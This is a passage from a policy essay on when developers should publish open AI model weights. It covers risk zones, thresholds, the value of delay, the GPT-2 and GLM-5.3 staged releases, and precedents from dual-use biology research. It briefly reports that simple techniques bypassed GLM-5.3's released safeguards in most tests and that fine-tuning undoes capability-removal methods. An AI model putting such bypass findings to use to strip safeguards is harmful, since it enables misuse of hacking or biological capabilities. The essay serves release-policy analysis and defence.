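- **Enabling capability** is what the model can do without safeguards, including after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it.
- **Societal resilience** is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

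A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework recommends an overall judgment on this and gives no formula. It then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for versions that people modify after release, so the developer may publish the weights with ordinary documentation and follow-up. In the yellow zone, the developer needs extra safeguards and should consider a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting the model while the review continues. In the red zone, the developer suspends publication until a new evaluation.

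The framework sets lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can reduce some of the risk by controlling access. Open weights reach every kind of user at once, from people who can't alter the model to teams with resources comparable to the developer's.

This reasoning is sound, but the framework doesn't state how much lower the thresholds should be. Two careful reviewers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and a developer could argue for the more convenient one. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it has an interest in how people apply the rules. The framework also doesn't analyse the risk of losing control over AI, because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases this risk.

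Societal resilience is especially hard to judge. Published weights reach every country, including those with the weakest defences, so a reviewer has to look beyond the developer's home country. Thinking Machines Lab, which also makes the readiness of defenders a condition of release, admits that it doesn't yet know how to measure that readiness.

Reviewers could at least check specific preparations. If a model is good at hacking, they could ask before its release whether the maintainers of widely used software have fixed the flaws it found. For biology, they could ask how many DNA suppliers screen their orders.

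### Conditions attached to an approval

If reviewers find a problem, they can let the developer fix it before publication, for example by trying to remove a dangerous skill from the finished model. The reviewers then have to attack the new version as hard as the old one, because removal often only hides the knowledge. The framework cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading removal methods. Researchers are also trying to confine selected skills to a separate part of the model during training, so that the developer can leave that part out of the release. So far they have shown this only in small models.

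Publishing a smaller model first gives reviewers some evidence about how people alter and use the whole family. If someone quickly restores a removed skill, the developer can hold back the larger model. But good results with a small model don't show that the large one is safe. The framework cites evidence that the gap between what a model can do with and without its safeguards widens as models grow. A smaller model also runs on more people's machines, so it needs its own review. Thinking Machines released the larger Inkling first and held back the weights of Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

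Reviewers can also require the developer to warn defenders and give them hosted access before it publishes the weights. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. To make this condition enforceable, the reviewer should specify who gets access and what they must finish before the next step, such as patching serious flaws.

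Some developers might prefer to let only approved people download the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for models that are too dangerous for general release but useful to science, and compare it to how the UK Biobank shares medical data with vetted researchers. This is reasonable for a small group under strict security rules, but a developer who gives the weights to hundreds of recipients should expect a leak.

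Every decision should have a date for a fresh review. An approval reflects the attack methods that existed during testing, so if the developer waits six months to publish, the reviewers should test the model again with newer methods. A refusal also needs a date, because better defences may make the model safe enough to publish, and without a deadline a cautious reviewer could leave the case closed. A review after publication can show whether the reviewers' predictions were right and whether they should change the limit for the next model, although nobody can recall the weights by then.

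The developer must also have the model retested if it changes the model before publication. The framework's list of such changes covers the training data, the later stages of training, the model's design, its use of tools and how the developer releases it. Reviewers need to repeat only the tests that a change could affect. Correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation requires no retesting, but training the model to work for hours without supervision could mean repeating most of the tests.

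### Who has to prove what

Özcan and colleagues want developers to open models only when there is credible evidence that the risks can be managed. They point to safety cases, which the UK AI Security Institute has promoted. In a safety case, the developer makes a precise claim about the model's safety and supports it with evidence and an argument that others can examine. This standard is a middle position between requiring critics to prove that a model is dangerous and requiring the developer to prove that it is safe. Under the first rule, a developer can benefit from poor testing. No developer could meet the second, because no test rules out every future attack.

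The burden of proof should probably depend on what the model can do. A reviewer should have to give a specific reason for delaying a model far weaker than those already public. Once early tests show that a model is close to the limit, the developer should have to make the case for publication, since it has the best information and can pay for more tests. If the evidence is still unclear when the review ends, the developer would keep the model hosted. An American law might have to work differently, because courts that treated weights as speech could make the government prove the danger.

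Whoever bears the burden, both sides should agree on the thresholds before anyone sees the results. Koessler and colleagues argue that this helps prevent motivated reasoning, in which people find arguments for the answer they already want. A developer whose model scores 62 against a limit of 60 can easily find reasons why the limit should have been 65. OpenAI recorded thresholds for gpt-oss in advance but kept them secret, so outsiders could not check them.

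Thresholds can also tempt developers to understate risk. Someone other than the developer should therefore run or check the tests that determine whether the weights are published. If a test is faulty, the reviewers should fix it and run it again without changing the threshold. They can reconsider the threshold before the next model arrives.

### Weighing a wrong approval against a wrong refusal

How cautious a reviewer should be depends on the cost of refusing a safe model and the cost of publishing a dangerous one. Suppose the first is $1 billion in lost benefits to society and the second is $99 billion in net harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, publishing is better on average only if p × 99 is less than (1 − p) × 1, which means p must be below 1%. If the harm were only $9 billion, the reviewer could accept a chance of up to 10%.

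A refusal loses fewer of the model's benefits if it isn't final. If the reviewer can look again in six months and a refusal therefore loses only half of them, the acceptable chance of danger in the first example falls to about 0.5%. But if another developer is likely to publish an equally dangerous model within those six months, refusal also prevents much less harm, and the acceptable chance rises again.

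These calculations are less exact than they look, because two honest reviewers might differ tenfold in their estimates of p. They also don't settle how to compare lives with scientific progress, or how cautious to be when the estimates are doubtful. Koessler and colleagues consider these value judgments and think regulators are the most legitimate people to make them.

The two mistakes also have different consequences for reviewers and developers. If an approved model helps somebody start an epidemic, everyone will know who approved it, but hardly anyone will notice a medicine that a refused model might have helped discover. Reviewers may therefore refuse too often, while developers, who lose money when a model is refused, have the opposite incentive. A public record of refusals, with reasons and review dates, would at least let outsiders look for excessive caution.

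### A sample decision table

The table uses the invented scale from the start of this section, on which serious danger begins at 70 and the limit, which includes a safety margin, is 60. The distance from the best closed models determines how hard the reviewers test, and the fixed limit determines most verdicts. Reviewers would fill in the table separately for each kind of danger and apply the strictest result. The model that scored 62 would stay hosted because the best open model scored only 60. There is no exception above 70, since an official release could bring a seriously dangerous model to many more people even if a similar one were already public.

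| Worst-case score | Compared with the best open model | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | No more than 5% higher | Publish | Record the increase against a fixed baseline |
| Below 60 | More than 5% higher | Publish in stages | Give defenders hosted access first and publish the weights last |
| 60 to 69 | Higher | Host without publishing | Allow the developer to remove the dangerous skill and return for new tests; review again within six months |
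| 60 to 69 | Clearly no higher | Publish only as an exception | Check that the model is no easier to run or alter and adds nothing when used with others; explain the exception publicly |
| 70 or above | Any result | Refuse | Limit any hosted access to vetted users; set a date for a fresh review |
| Still rising when the review window closes | Any result | Postpone the decision | Extend the tests and keep the weights private |

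## Does delaying publication reduce harm?

Some of the verdicts in that table only delay publication. During a delay, people who would have used the model well must do without it, but reviewers may discover a danger while the developer can still withhold the weights, and defenders may have time to prepare. Both benefits are smaller if somebody else publishes a similar model in the meantime.

### The value of waiting

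Economists worked out the basic argument for delay in 1974, in papers about the environment. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wild area that a company could build on now or later. Nobody can restore a wilderness, so building now gives up the chance to act on what people later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher showed that losing this chance counts against building now, even for somebody who doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result and called it the irreversibility effect. He showed that people who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

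Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model stays useful for two periods and brings society a benefit of 1 in each period it is available. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it causes a single harm of 15. Publishing now has an expected value of 2 − 0.1 × 15 = 0.5, compared with 0 for never publishing.

Suppose that waiting one period reveals whether the model is dangerous. The developer gives up the first period's benefit and then publishes only if the model is safe. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 1, or 0.9, which is nearly twice the value of publishing now.

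The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what people learn. If reviewers learned nothing and the developer published anyway, waiting would be worth 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The value of a review that catches only some dangerous models is between these values, and with these numbers it must catch more than about 71% of them to be worth the wait.

Supporters of early publication could object that people learn most about a model by using it. If use were the only way to learn about a model, waiting would be pointless. Hosting the model first partly answers this objection, because people can use it while the developer can still withdraw it.

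### When a rival may publish first

The example so far assumes that nobody else can publish an equivalent model. Let q be the chance that a rival does so after the first period, whatever the reviewers have found. If a rival publishes, society gets the second period's benefit of 1 but also the expected harm of 1.5, for a total of −0.5. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 − q) − 0.5 × q, or 0.9 − 1.4q. Waiting beats publishing now only if q is below about 29%.

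This limit is strict because waiting uses up half of the model's useful life. A 30-day review of a model that will be useful for a year uses up only a twelfth. If the benefit over the whole year is still 2 and the review still reveals any danger, waiting is better as long as q is below about 87%, so a short review can make sense even when competition is fierce.

### How far behind are open models?

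The gap between open and closed models gives a rough idea of q for a developer whose model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind closed models in hacking. In July 2026, it estimated a gap of four to seven months, based on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

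The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the same model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It also matched the model's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February, but matched its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a slightly longer gap for hacking. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses general benchmarks and puts the best open model about three months behind closed models, and the best American open model about six.

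The table converts a gap into a value of q on the assumption that a rival is equally likely to catch up in any month. It covers a model that will be useful for a year and uses the other numbers from the example.

| Length of the wait | Waiting wins if q is below | q if rivals take six months on average | q if rivals take three months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 87% | 15% | 28% |
| 3 months | 63% | 39% | 63% |
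| 6 months | 29% | 63% | 86% |

On these assumptions, a one-month wait is clearly worthwhile, the value of a three-month wait depends on how fast rivals are, and a six-month wait is not worth it in either case.

A developer shouldn't estimate q from an average gap alone, though. If a rival has announced a launch for next week, q is close to 1 regardless of the average. The rival's model also has to be equivalent in the dangerous ability, which general rankings may not show. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on an index of general ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%.

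Rivals may also be closer than the gap suggests. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so another well-equipped laboratory could have started from the same weights.

### Whom does a delay hold back?

A delay affects people less if they can get the model, or a similar one, another way. A state agency or a criminal organisation may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model, but a small hospital usually can't. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this difference mathematically and shows that withholding weights can delay defenders more than the most capable attackers.

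The mathematical model assumes that sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for the withheld AI model, and that ordinary defenders need about 1.43. After a year of withholding, a given sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still having no substitute, and a given defender has a 50% chance. If the AI model is equally useful to both, publishing it at that point would help the defender more. But opportunistic attackers, a third group, would never go to the trouble of finding a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the AI model.

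Commey compares four policies by adding up their benefits and harms over time, with a one-time penalty for open release because nobody can recall the copies. With the baseline numbers, giving selected defenders the model first and publishing it later scores best, at −1.067. Publishing at once with safeguards comes close, at −1.112. Keeping the model hosted scores −1.459, and publishing with minimal restrictions scores −1.955.

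The best head start for defenders in this calculation is 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating that as a recommendation because it is close to the model's two-year maximum. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate publication with safeguards is the best option in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, hosting in 18.3% and minimally restricted publication in 6.8%. With a wider range of assumptions, hosting is best almost as often as publication with safeguards.

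These percentages count combinations of assumptions, so they aren't the chances that each policy is right. None of the inputs comes from data. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long attackers and defenders take to find substitutes, and how much harm comes from people who would attack only if a model were easy to get.

Two simplifications in the paper's model matter especially for open weights. It assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a rival publishes its weights, both can download them on the same day. It also assumes that the developer commits to a release date in advance, which rules out discovering a danger during the wait and cancelling the release. That possibility made waiting worthwhile in the two-period example. The paper is much more useful for asking who gains from a delay than for deciding how long the delay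 should last.

### Nine months with GPT-2

The best-known staged release of a language model began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive text, so it published only the smallest version. Larger ones followed in May and August, and the largest in November, 264 days after the announcement. Each stage lasted about 11 to 16 weeks.

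OpenAI and its research partners used the delay to study GPT-2's risks. *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019) reports that readers found the largest version's text only slightly more convincing than the next largest version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest version's text about 95% of the time, and published the detector with the weights. By then, the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

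The delay therefore gave OpenAI some evidence in favour of publishing and produced one modest defence, but OpenAI still published the largest version unaltered. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of that version, trained from scratch, in August, so a similar model was available elsewhere for the last two and a half months of the delay.

GPT-2 was far too weak to help anyone build a weapon, so the lack of serious misuse is little evidence of what delaying a dangerous model would achieve today.

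Few open developers report following the example. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of 16 prominent open models and found no mention of staged deployment, though a developer may stage a release without saying so. They think a fine-tuning service could be a useful stage before publication. The developer would normally let customers train on harmful data at this stage, to see how people might misuse the published weights.

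Another option is split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's machine and the rest stays on the developer's servers. This gives users more direct access to the model without giving them all of it, but it is slow because the two parts have to keep exchanging data. Researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part of a large model.

### Two weeks with GLM-5.3

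GLM-5.3 is a better test of staged release because it has abilities that worry governments. Z.ai gave the model to vetted security partners first. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The release was still limited to the partners on August 18, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), and the weights came out on August 28.

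The public knows little about what Z.ai learned in those 14 days. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says this ability "developed faster than we expected" and gives benchmark scores, but reports no findings from the evaluation. *GLM-5.3* (2026), by the German technology site KIberblick, points out that outsiders cannot judge what the delay achieved.

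One visible change from the previous model, GLM-5.2, was the licence. GLM-5.2 had a standard open-source licence with almost no conditions. The new licence requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before offering GLM-5.3 as a commercial service. This requirement could make the largest cloud companies more careful, but it would not affect criminals who run the model themselves. The licence change may not have resulted from the evaluation.

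The two weeks may have strengthened the safeguards, but the safeguards were still weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to publish such a comparison, but the result is unsurprising for safeguards in published weights.

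The model's size may have limited the damage more than the delay did. KIberblick notes that even the most compressed version is 217 gigabytes, too large for an ordinary computer. It argues that anyone with suitable hardware could also have afforded a subscription to a hosted model. That is true, but the provider of a hosted model could ban them. Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads of the model in a month.

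Z.ai did give defenders some help. On the day of the announcement, it launched a service that scans open-source code for flaws, and a website listing more than 2,400 flaws that its models had found, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity. Z.ai had found the flaws before the two weeks began, so they aren't evidence of what the partners achieved in that time.

Defenders gained much more time from the closed models' lead than from Z.ai's delay. The selected defenders who had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had between four and five months before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared, about ten times as long as the delay. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

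Z.ai deserves credit for delaying a release that would have brought it attention and customers. Other open developers have waited about as long between announcing a model and publishing its weights, without presenting the wait as a safety review. Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3 and 12 days with its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. A two-week delay is therefore close to normal practice, and it helps only if reviewers or defenders use the time well. Z.ai's next delay would be much more informative if the company published what its partners tested, what they found and what it changed as a result.

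### The most optimistic developer decides

Delay is harder when several developers could publish equivalent models, because any one of them can end the delay by publishing. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Even if every developer wants to do the right thing, their estimates of the risk will differ. The one that most underestimates the risk will publish, and the others' caution will make little difference.

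Suppose that five developers have equivalent models and that publishing would cause a net harm of 1 unit. Each developer estimates the effect independently, with a typical error of 1 unit in either direction (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1). Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one of the five makes this mistake is 58%, and with ten developers it is 82%.

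If the five developers shared their estimates and all followed the average, the chance of a wrong publication would fall to about 1%. With a majority vote, it would fall to about 3%. Requiring unanimity would cause the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic developer could block a good release. If publication had a net benefit of 1, the five would unanimously approve it only 42% of the time.

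Real developers make errors that are less independent than this, because they read the same research and use similar tests. They also share a commercial interest in publishing, and averaging does not correct a bias that everyone has.

In the case of GPT-2, one person's decision to hold back a copy did not stop others from publishing theirs. In June 2019 Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had made his own copy of the largest version and would publish it. After talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, he decided not to, partly to avoid setting a precedent for overriding other people's caution. The Brown graduates published their copy two months later.

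Coordination between developers would lower q directly. They would only have to agree to run the same tests before publishing and to tell one another if they find a serious danger. A short delay needs the cooperation only of developers who could publish an equivalent model within that time. For the most capable open models, that is probably a handful of companies.

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI already uses the same red lines as DeepSeek's policy. But sharing red lines isn't the same as agreeing to delay publication, and a company that expects its rivals to break such an agreement has a reason to publish first. Competition law may also restrict agreements between companies to hold back products, so a government or standards body might have to set a common waiting period.

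### How long do defenders need?

A head start protects people only if defenders finish preparing before attackers get the model or a substitute. Commey gives a formula for the chance of this, based on how quickly defenders deploy their protection, how quickly attackers find substitutes and how long the head start lasts. The table applies the formula to several lengths of time, using the paper's assumption that defenders need about five months on average.

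| Head start | Attackers need about a year on average | Attackers need three months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as with GLM-5.3 | 9% | 8% |
| 30 days | 18% | 16% |
| 120 days | 49% | 34% |
| 264 days, as with GPT-2 | 66% | 38% |
| No limit | 72% | 38% |

The five months are an assumption, but two weeks would be short by the standards of computer security. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, Project Zero usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Defenders who receive a model that finds thousands of flaws at once may need longer, because people still have to check each fix.

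The right-hand column shows that if attackers find substitutes quickly, extending the head start from 120 days to 264 adds only four percentage points. In that case, paying for more people to write and install fixes would do more good than a longer delay.

Preparation can also make waiting worthwhile when a rival is certain to publish. If defenders in the two-period example use the first period to reduce the harm from a dangerous model from 15 to 5, waiting is at least as good as publishing now, whatever the value of q. Such a reduction is realistic for some software flaws but much less so for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes years and rivals are only months behind. Even for biological weapons, a few weeks' delay is useful if it lets reviewers discover that the developer shouldn't publish at all.

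Commey recommends tying defenders' head start to what they have finished, such as tested fixes and coverage of widely used open-source software. Without such milestones, a developer can announce a delay that makes nobody safer. But relying on milestones alone could let a slow defender hold up publication indefinitely, so the plan also needs a review date. The review should come sooner if a rival publishes an equivalent model, if running such models becomes much cheaper, or if defenders fail to deploy the protection they promised.

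## How biology has reviewed dangerous research before publication

AI developers have delayed only a few releases for safety, so their record offers few lessons. Biologists have a longer record, having argued for more than twenty years over papers that might help someone start an epidemic and that, like a model's weights, can't be recalled once published. Such work is called dual-use research because its results can be used both to protect people and to cause serious harm.

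The argument intensified in 2001, when Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations reported that their altered mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so some experts feared that the paper would help somebody defeat the smallpox vaccine. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that others thought the mousepox paper was useful because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

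### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it have died. It had never caused a pandemic because it did not pass easily between people. In 2011 two research groups found evidence that this could change when they altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use in place of people. Ron Fouchier led one group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both groups wanted to learn how the virus might adapt to people in nature, so that health officials would know which changes to look for.

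Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to the journal Science. Kawaoka sent his to Nature. The US government, which had funded the research, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of independent experts, to read both papers. On December 20 the government announced the board's advice that the journals publish the main findings but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the advice with the other official statements.

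The board was unanimous. Its members later wrote that the possible harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and called their advice unprecedented in the life sciences. The board could only advise, and the government passed its recommendation to the authors and editors without making it binding. The journals voluntarily held the papers back.

On January 20, 2012, flu researchers including Fouchier and Kawaoka announced that they would stop the most worrying experiments for 60 days while governments discussed what to do. The pause eventually lasted about a year, according to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*

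### Why nobody could share the missing details

The board's advice could work only if the people who needed the details still got them. Laboratories that monitor bird flu needed the details in order to recognise dangerous changes in local viruses, and vaccine developers could use them too. The US government said it was working on a secure way to share the information with people who had a legitimate need.

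In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva to discuss the problem. The group included people who had worked on the studies and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full papers and the shortened versions under tight security. They concluded that redaction, or publishing with details removed, was "not viable" for these two papers.

The participants' main objection was that nobody could set up the system quickly, and they considered the health need urgent. Somebody would have to decide who qualified for the details and which organisation would run the system. That organisation would have to send the information securely to laboratories around the world and stop the recipients from passing it on. The participants also doubted that redaction would protect much, because the researchers had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable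 scientist could work out what was missing.

American policy made it even harder to find a compromise between open publication and secrecy. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains that under a 1985 presidential directive, researchers could publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it. Export controls, where they applied, were the only restriction short of classification. Classifying the bird flu work was impractical because unclassified laboratories had already done it.

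Restricting publication also posed a diplomatic problem. Countries where bird flu circulates had shared virus samples with foreign laboratories, and in 2011 WHO members had agreed that those countries should benefit from the resulting research. The biosecurity board later worried that the United States would appear to withhold health information from other countries, which could make them less willing to cooperate.

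The Geneva group preferred full publication after the research had been explained to the public and the safety of further work with the viruses had been reviewed. It accepted that later cases might need a system for sharing restricted details. In March the board urged the US government to build one quickly. The legal and diplomatic difficulties remained, but the pressure to solve them eased once both papers were on their way to full publication.

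### The second vote

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. By then Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers, and board members also saw unpublished data and received a classified security briefing. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after more revisions.

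The majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New evidence about the virus in nature had also made the findings look more useful for surveillance. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would give an attacker immediate help. They also doubted the benefits, because wild viruses might evolve differently and existing surveillance was unlikely to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

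The board had good reasons to reconsider, because both the papers and the evidence had changed. The split among the eighteen experts is more troubling, because they read the same paper and disagreed about whether it was dangerous, even with far more complete information than most reviewers of AI models get. A panel that reviews weights should therefore agree beforehand on how many votes it needs to approve or refuse publication.

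The Scientist reported that the government had accepted the board's new advice on April 20. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, which was 134 days after the government announced the original advice.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier's paper took another 51 days, partly because the Dutch government treated sending it to a foreign journal as an export. The government relied on a 2009 European regulation meant to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*, a report from a University of Minnesota news service, said he could face up to six years in prison and a $102,000 fine, but that it was unclear whether the law covered the paper.

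Fouchier eventually applied for the licence under protest, and the government granted it in late April. The European Society for Virology (2015) blames the licence for the gap between the two papers' publication dates, although Fouchier also had more revisions to make.

Erasmus Medical Center challenged the export licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would need permits in future. An appeal court annulled the ruling in 2015. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the appeal court found that the hospital had no case because it had already received its licence. The Dutch government still felt that the courts had vindicated its approach, but the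 courts had not settled whether it could require a licence for a scientific paper.

Unlike the American board, the Dutch government could threaten a scientist with prison. But its export-control law was poorly suited to reviewing research because it depended on whether information crossed a border, and the virologists could not tell whether Fouchier would have needed a licence to publish in a European journal. The US government had a similar problem in June 2026, when it used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's hosted models.

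### Other papers, other outcomes

Reviewers have approved publication in most of the well-known cases. In 2005 researchers published the genetic sequence of the 1918 flu virus, which had killed at least 50 million people, and described how they had reconstructed the virus. The journals decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The sequence is still public, but the US government has since become more cautious. In 2012 it put the reconstructed virus on a list of agents that required special review, and it now refuses to fund dangerous research that recreates extinct pathogens.

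In 2018 a Canadian team published a paper on making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. Critics feared it would encourage someone to try making smallpox the same way. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* groups this paper with the 1918 flu research and studies of two kinds of bird flu. In each case, editors, journal committees or outside boards considered the danger and decided in favor of publication.

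A botulinum toxin discovered in 2013 is the main exception. Its discoverers reported that it differed substantially from the seven known types and that existing antitoxins did not work against it. They published their findings without the genetic sequence needed to make the toxin. The journal allowed this "because no antitoxins as yet have been developed", which implied that the sequence could be published once there was an effective treatment.

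The discoverers later shared the bacteria with other laboratories. Lewis and colleagues report that those laboratories' tests contradicted the original claims about the sequence and the antitoxins. An existing antitoxin worked after all, so there was no longer a reason for secrecy, and the sequence has since become public. Until then, few groups could work on treatments or check whether the toxin was as dangerous as its discoverers believed.

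The same could happen with an AI model. A developer that says its model is too dangerous to publish may have made a mistake in testing, or may enjoy the publicity. Independent testers should therefore have access to withheld models as well as to those about to be released. Their results could justify releasing a withheld model earlier.

### What journal editors caught

In 2003 a group of 32 editors, mostly from American journals, agreed on voluntary guidelines for dangerous papers. They would ask for changes, or refuse to publish, when the potential harm outweighed the potential benefit to society.

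Journal editors rarely flagged papers as security risks. Rappert reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent three of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts for an extra security review. Nature's publisher received 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008. It flagged 28 as possibly dual-use and rejected none for that reason. These counts do not show how many papers the editors changed, and Rappert notes that there is generally little information about what such reviews decided.

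Many journals had no procedure for dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 life-science journals, of which 155 replied. Only 7.7% of the journals that replied had a written policy on such papers, and 5.8% had reviewed one in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use papers without having heard the term "dual use".

The low counts may mean that dangerous papers are rare. But Rappert points out that the United States increased its spending on biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, and one would expect that to produce more work of this kind. Editors may also have missed some dangers or been reluctant to reject an exciting paper. When they had concerns, they usually asked the authors for more detail about safety and then published the paper in full, often with an editorial about its scientific value.

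Three years after the bird flu dispute, biosecurity board members Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) concluded in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that the dual-use label had failed to clearly identify which research needed extra scrutiny.

### Moving the review to the start

In 2003, a committee of the US National Academies recommended that reviewers examine seven kinds of risky experiment before the work began. The biosecurity board proposed a system for these reviews in 2007, but the government had not formally responded when the bird flu papers arrived. The government issued its first policy on March 29, 2012, the day the board met for its second vote.

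The table shows how the main American policies changed.

| Policy | Research it covers | Who reviews the research | Strongest measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 pathogens and toxins | Funding agencies | Classify the work, or refuse or end funding |
| 2017 | Work likely to create or strengthen a pathogen that could cause a pandemic | A government panel, before funding | Refuse funding |
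| 2024 | More pathogens, toxins and kinds of experiment | Research institutions and funding agencies | Refuse or end funding |
| 2026 | Work on any biological agent that could make it more dangerous and seriously harm society | Institutions, agencies and one independent body for the whole government | Ban funding for the most dangerous work, and bar violators from grants for up to five years |

Under the 2012 policy, agencies checked progress reports as well as proposals, because a project could become dangerous after it started. If they found a risk, they and the researchers worked out a plan to reduce it. Agencies could still ask researchers to redact their papers voluntarily, so the policy kept some review before publication.

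The 2024 policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. COGR, an association of research institutions, said the policy vastly expanded the work requiring review and put substantial new burdens on researchers. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but they took more than 14 months.

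The replacement is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated July 20, 2026. It covers seven kinds of experiment, nearly the same as those in the 2012 policy, but drops the list of pathogens. It also bans federal funding for the dangerous work instead of only requiring a review. If a project might fall under the ban, the independent body decides whether it does and advises the funding agency. The body should answer within 90 days "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in urgent cases.

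Scientists must state in writing whether their project raises concerns. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists report no concerns. This helps address the weakness of journal screening, which relied heavily on people noticing a danger in work they wanted to publish.

The policy covers publication in much less detail. It suggests that journals "consider" closer review of risky papers but does not require it. The government relies almost entirely on stopping dangerous work before anyone has results to publish.

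Critics object most to the wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes it is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the government should invest in safer laboratories and training instead of banning research that could help prevent disease.

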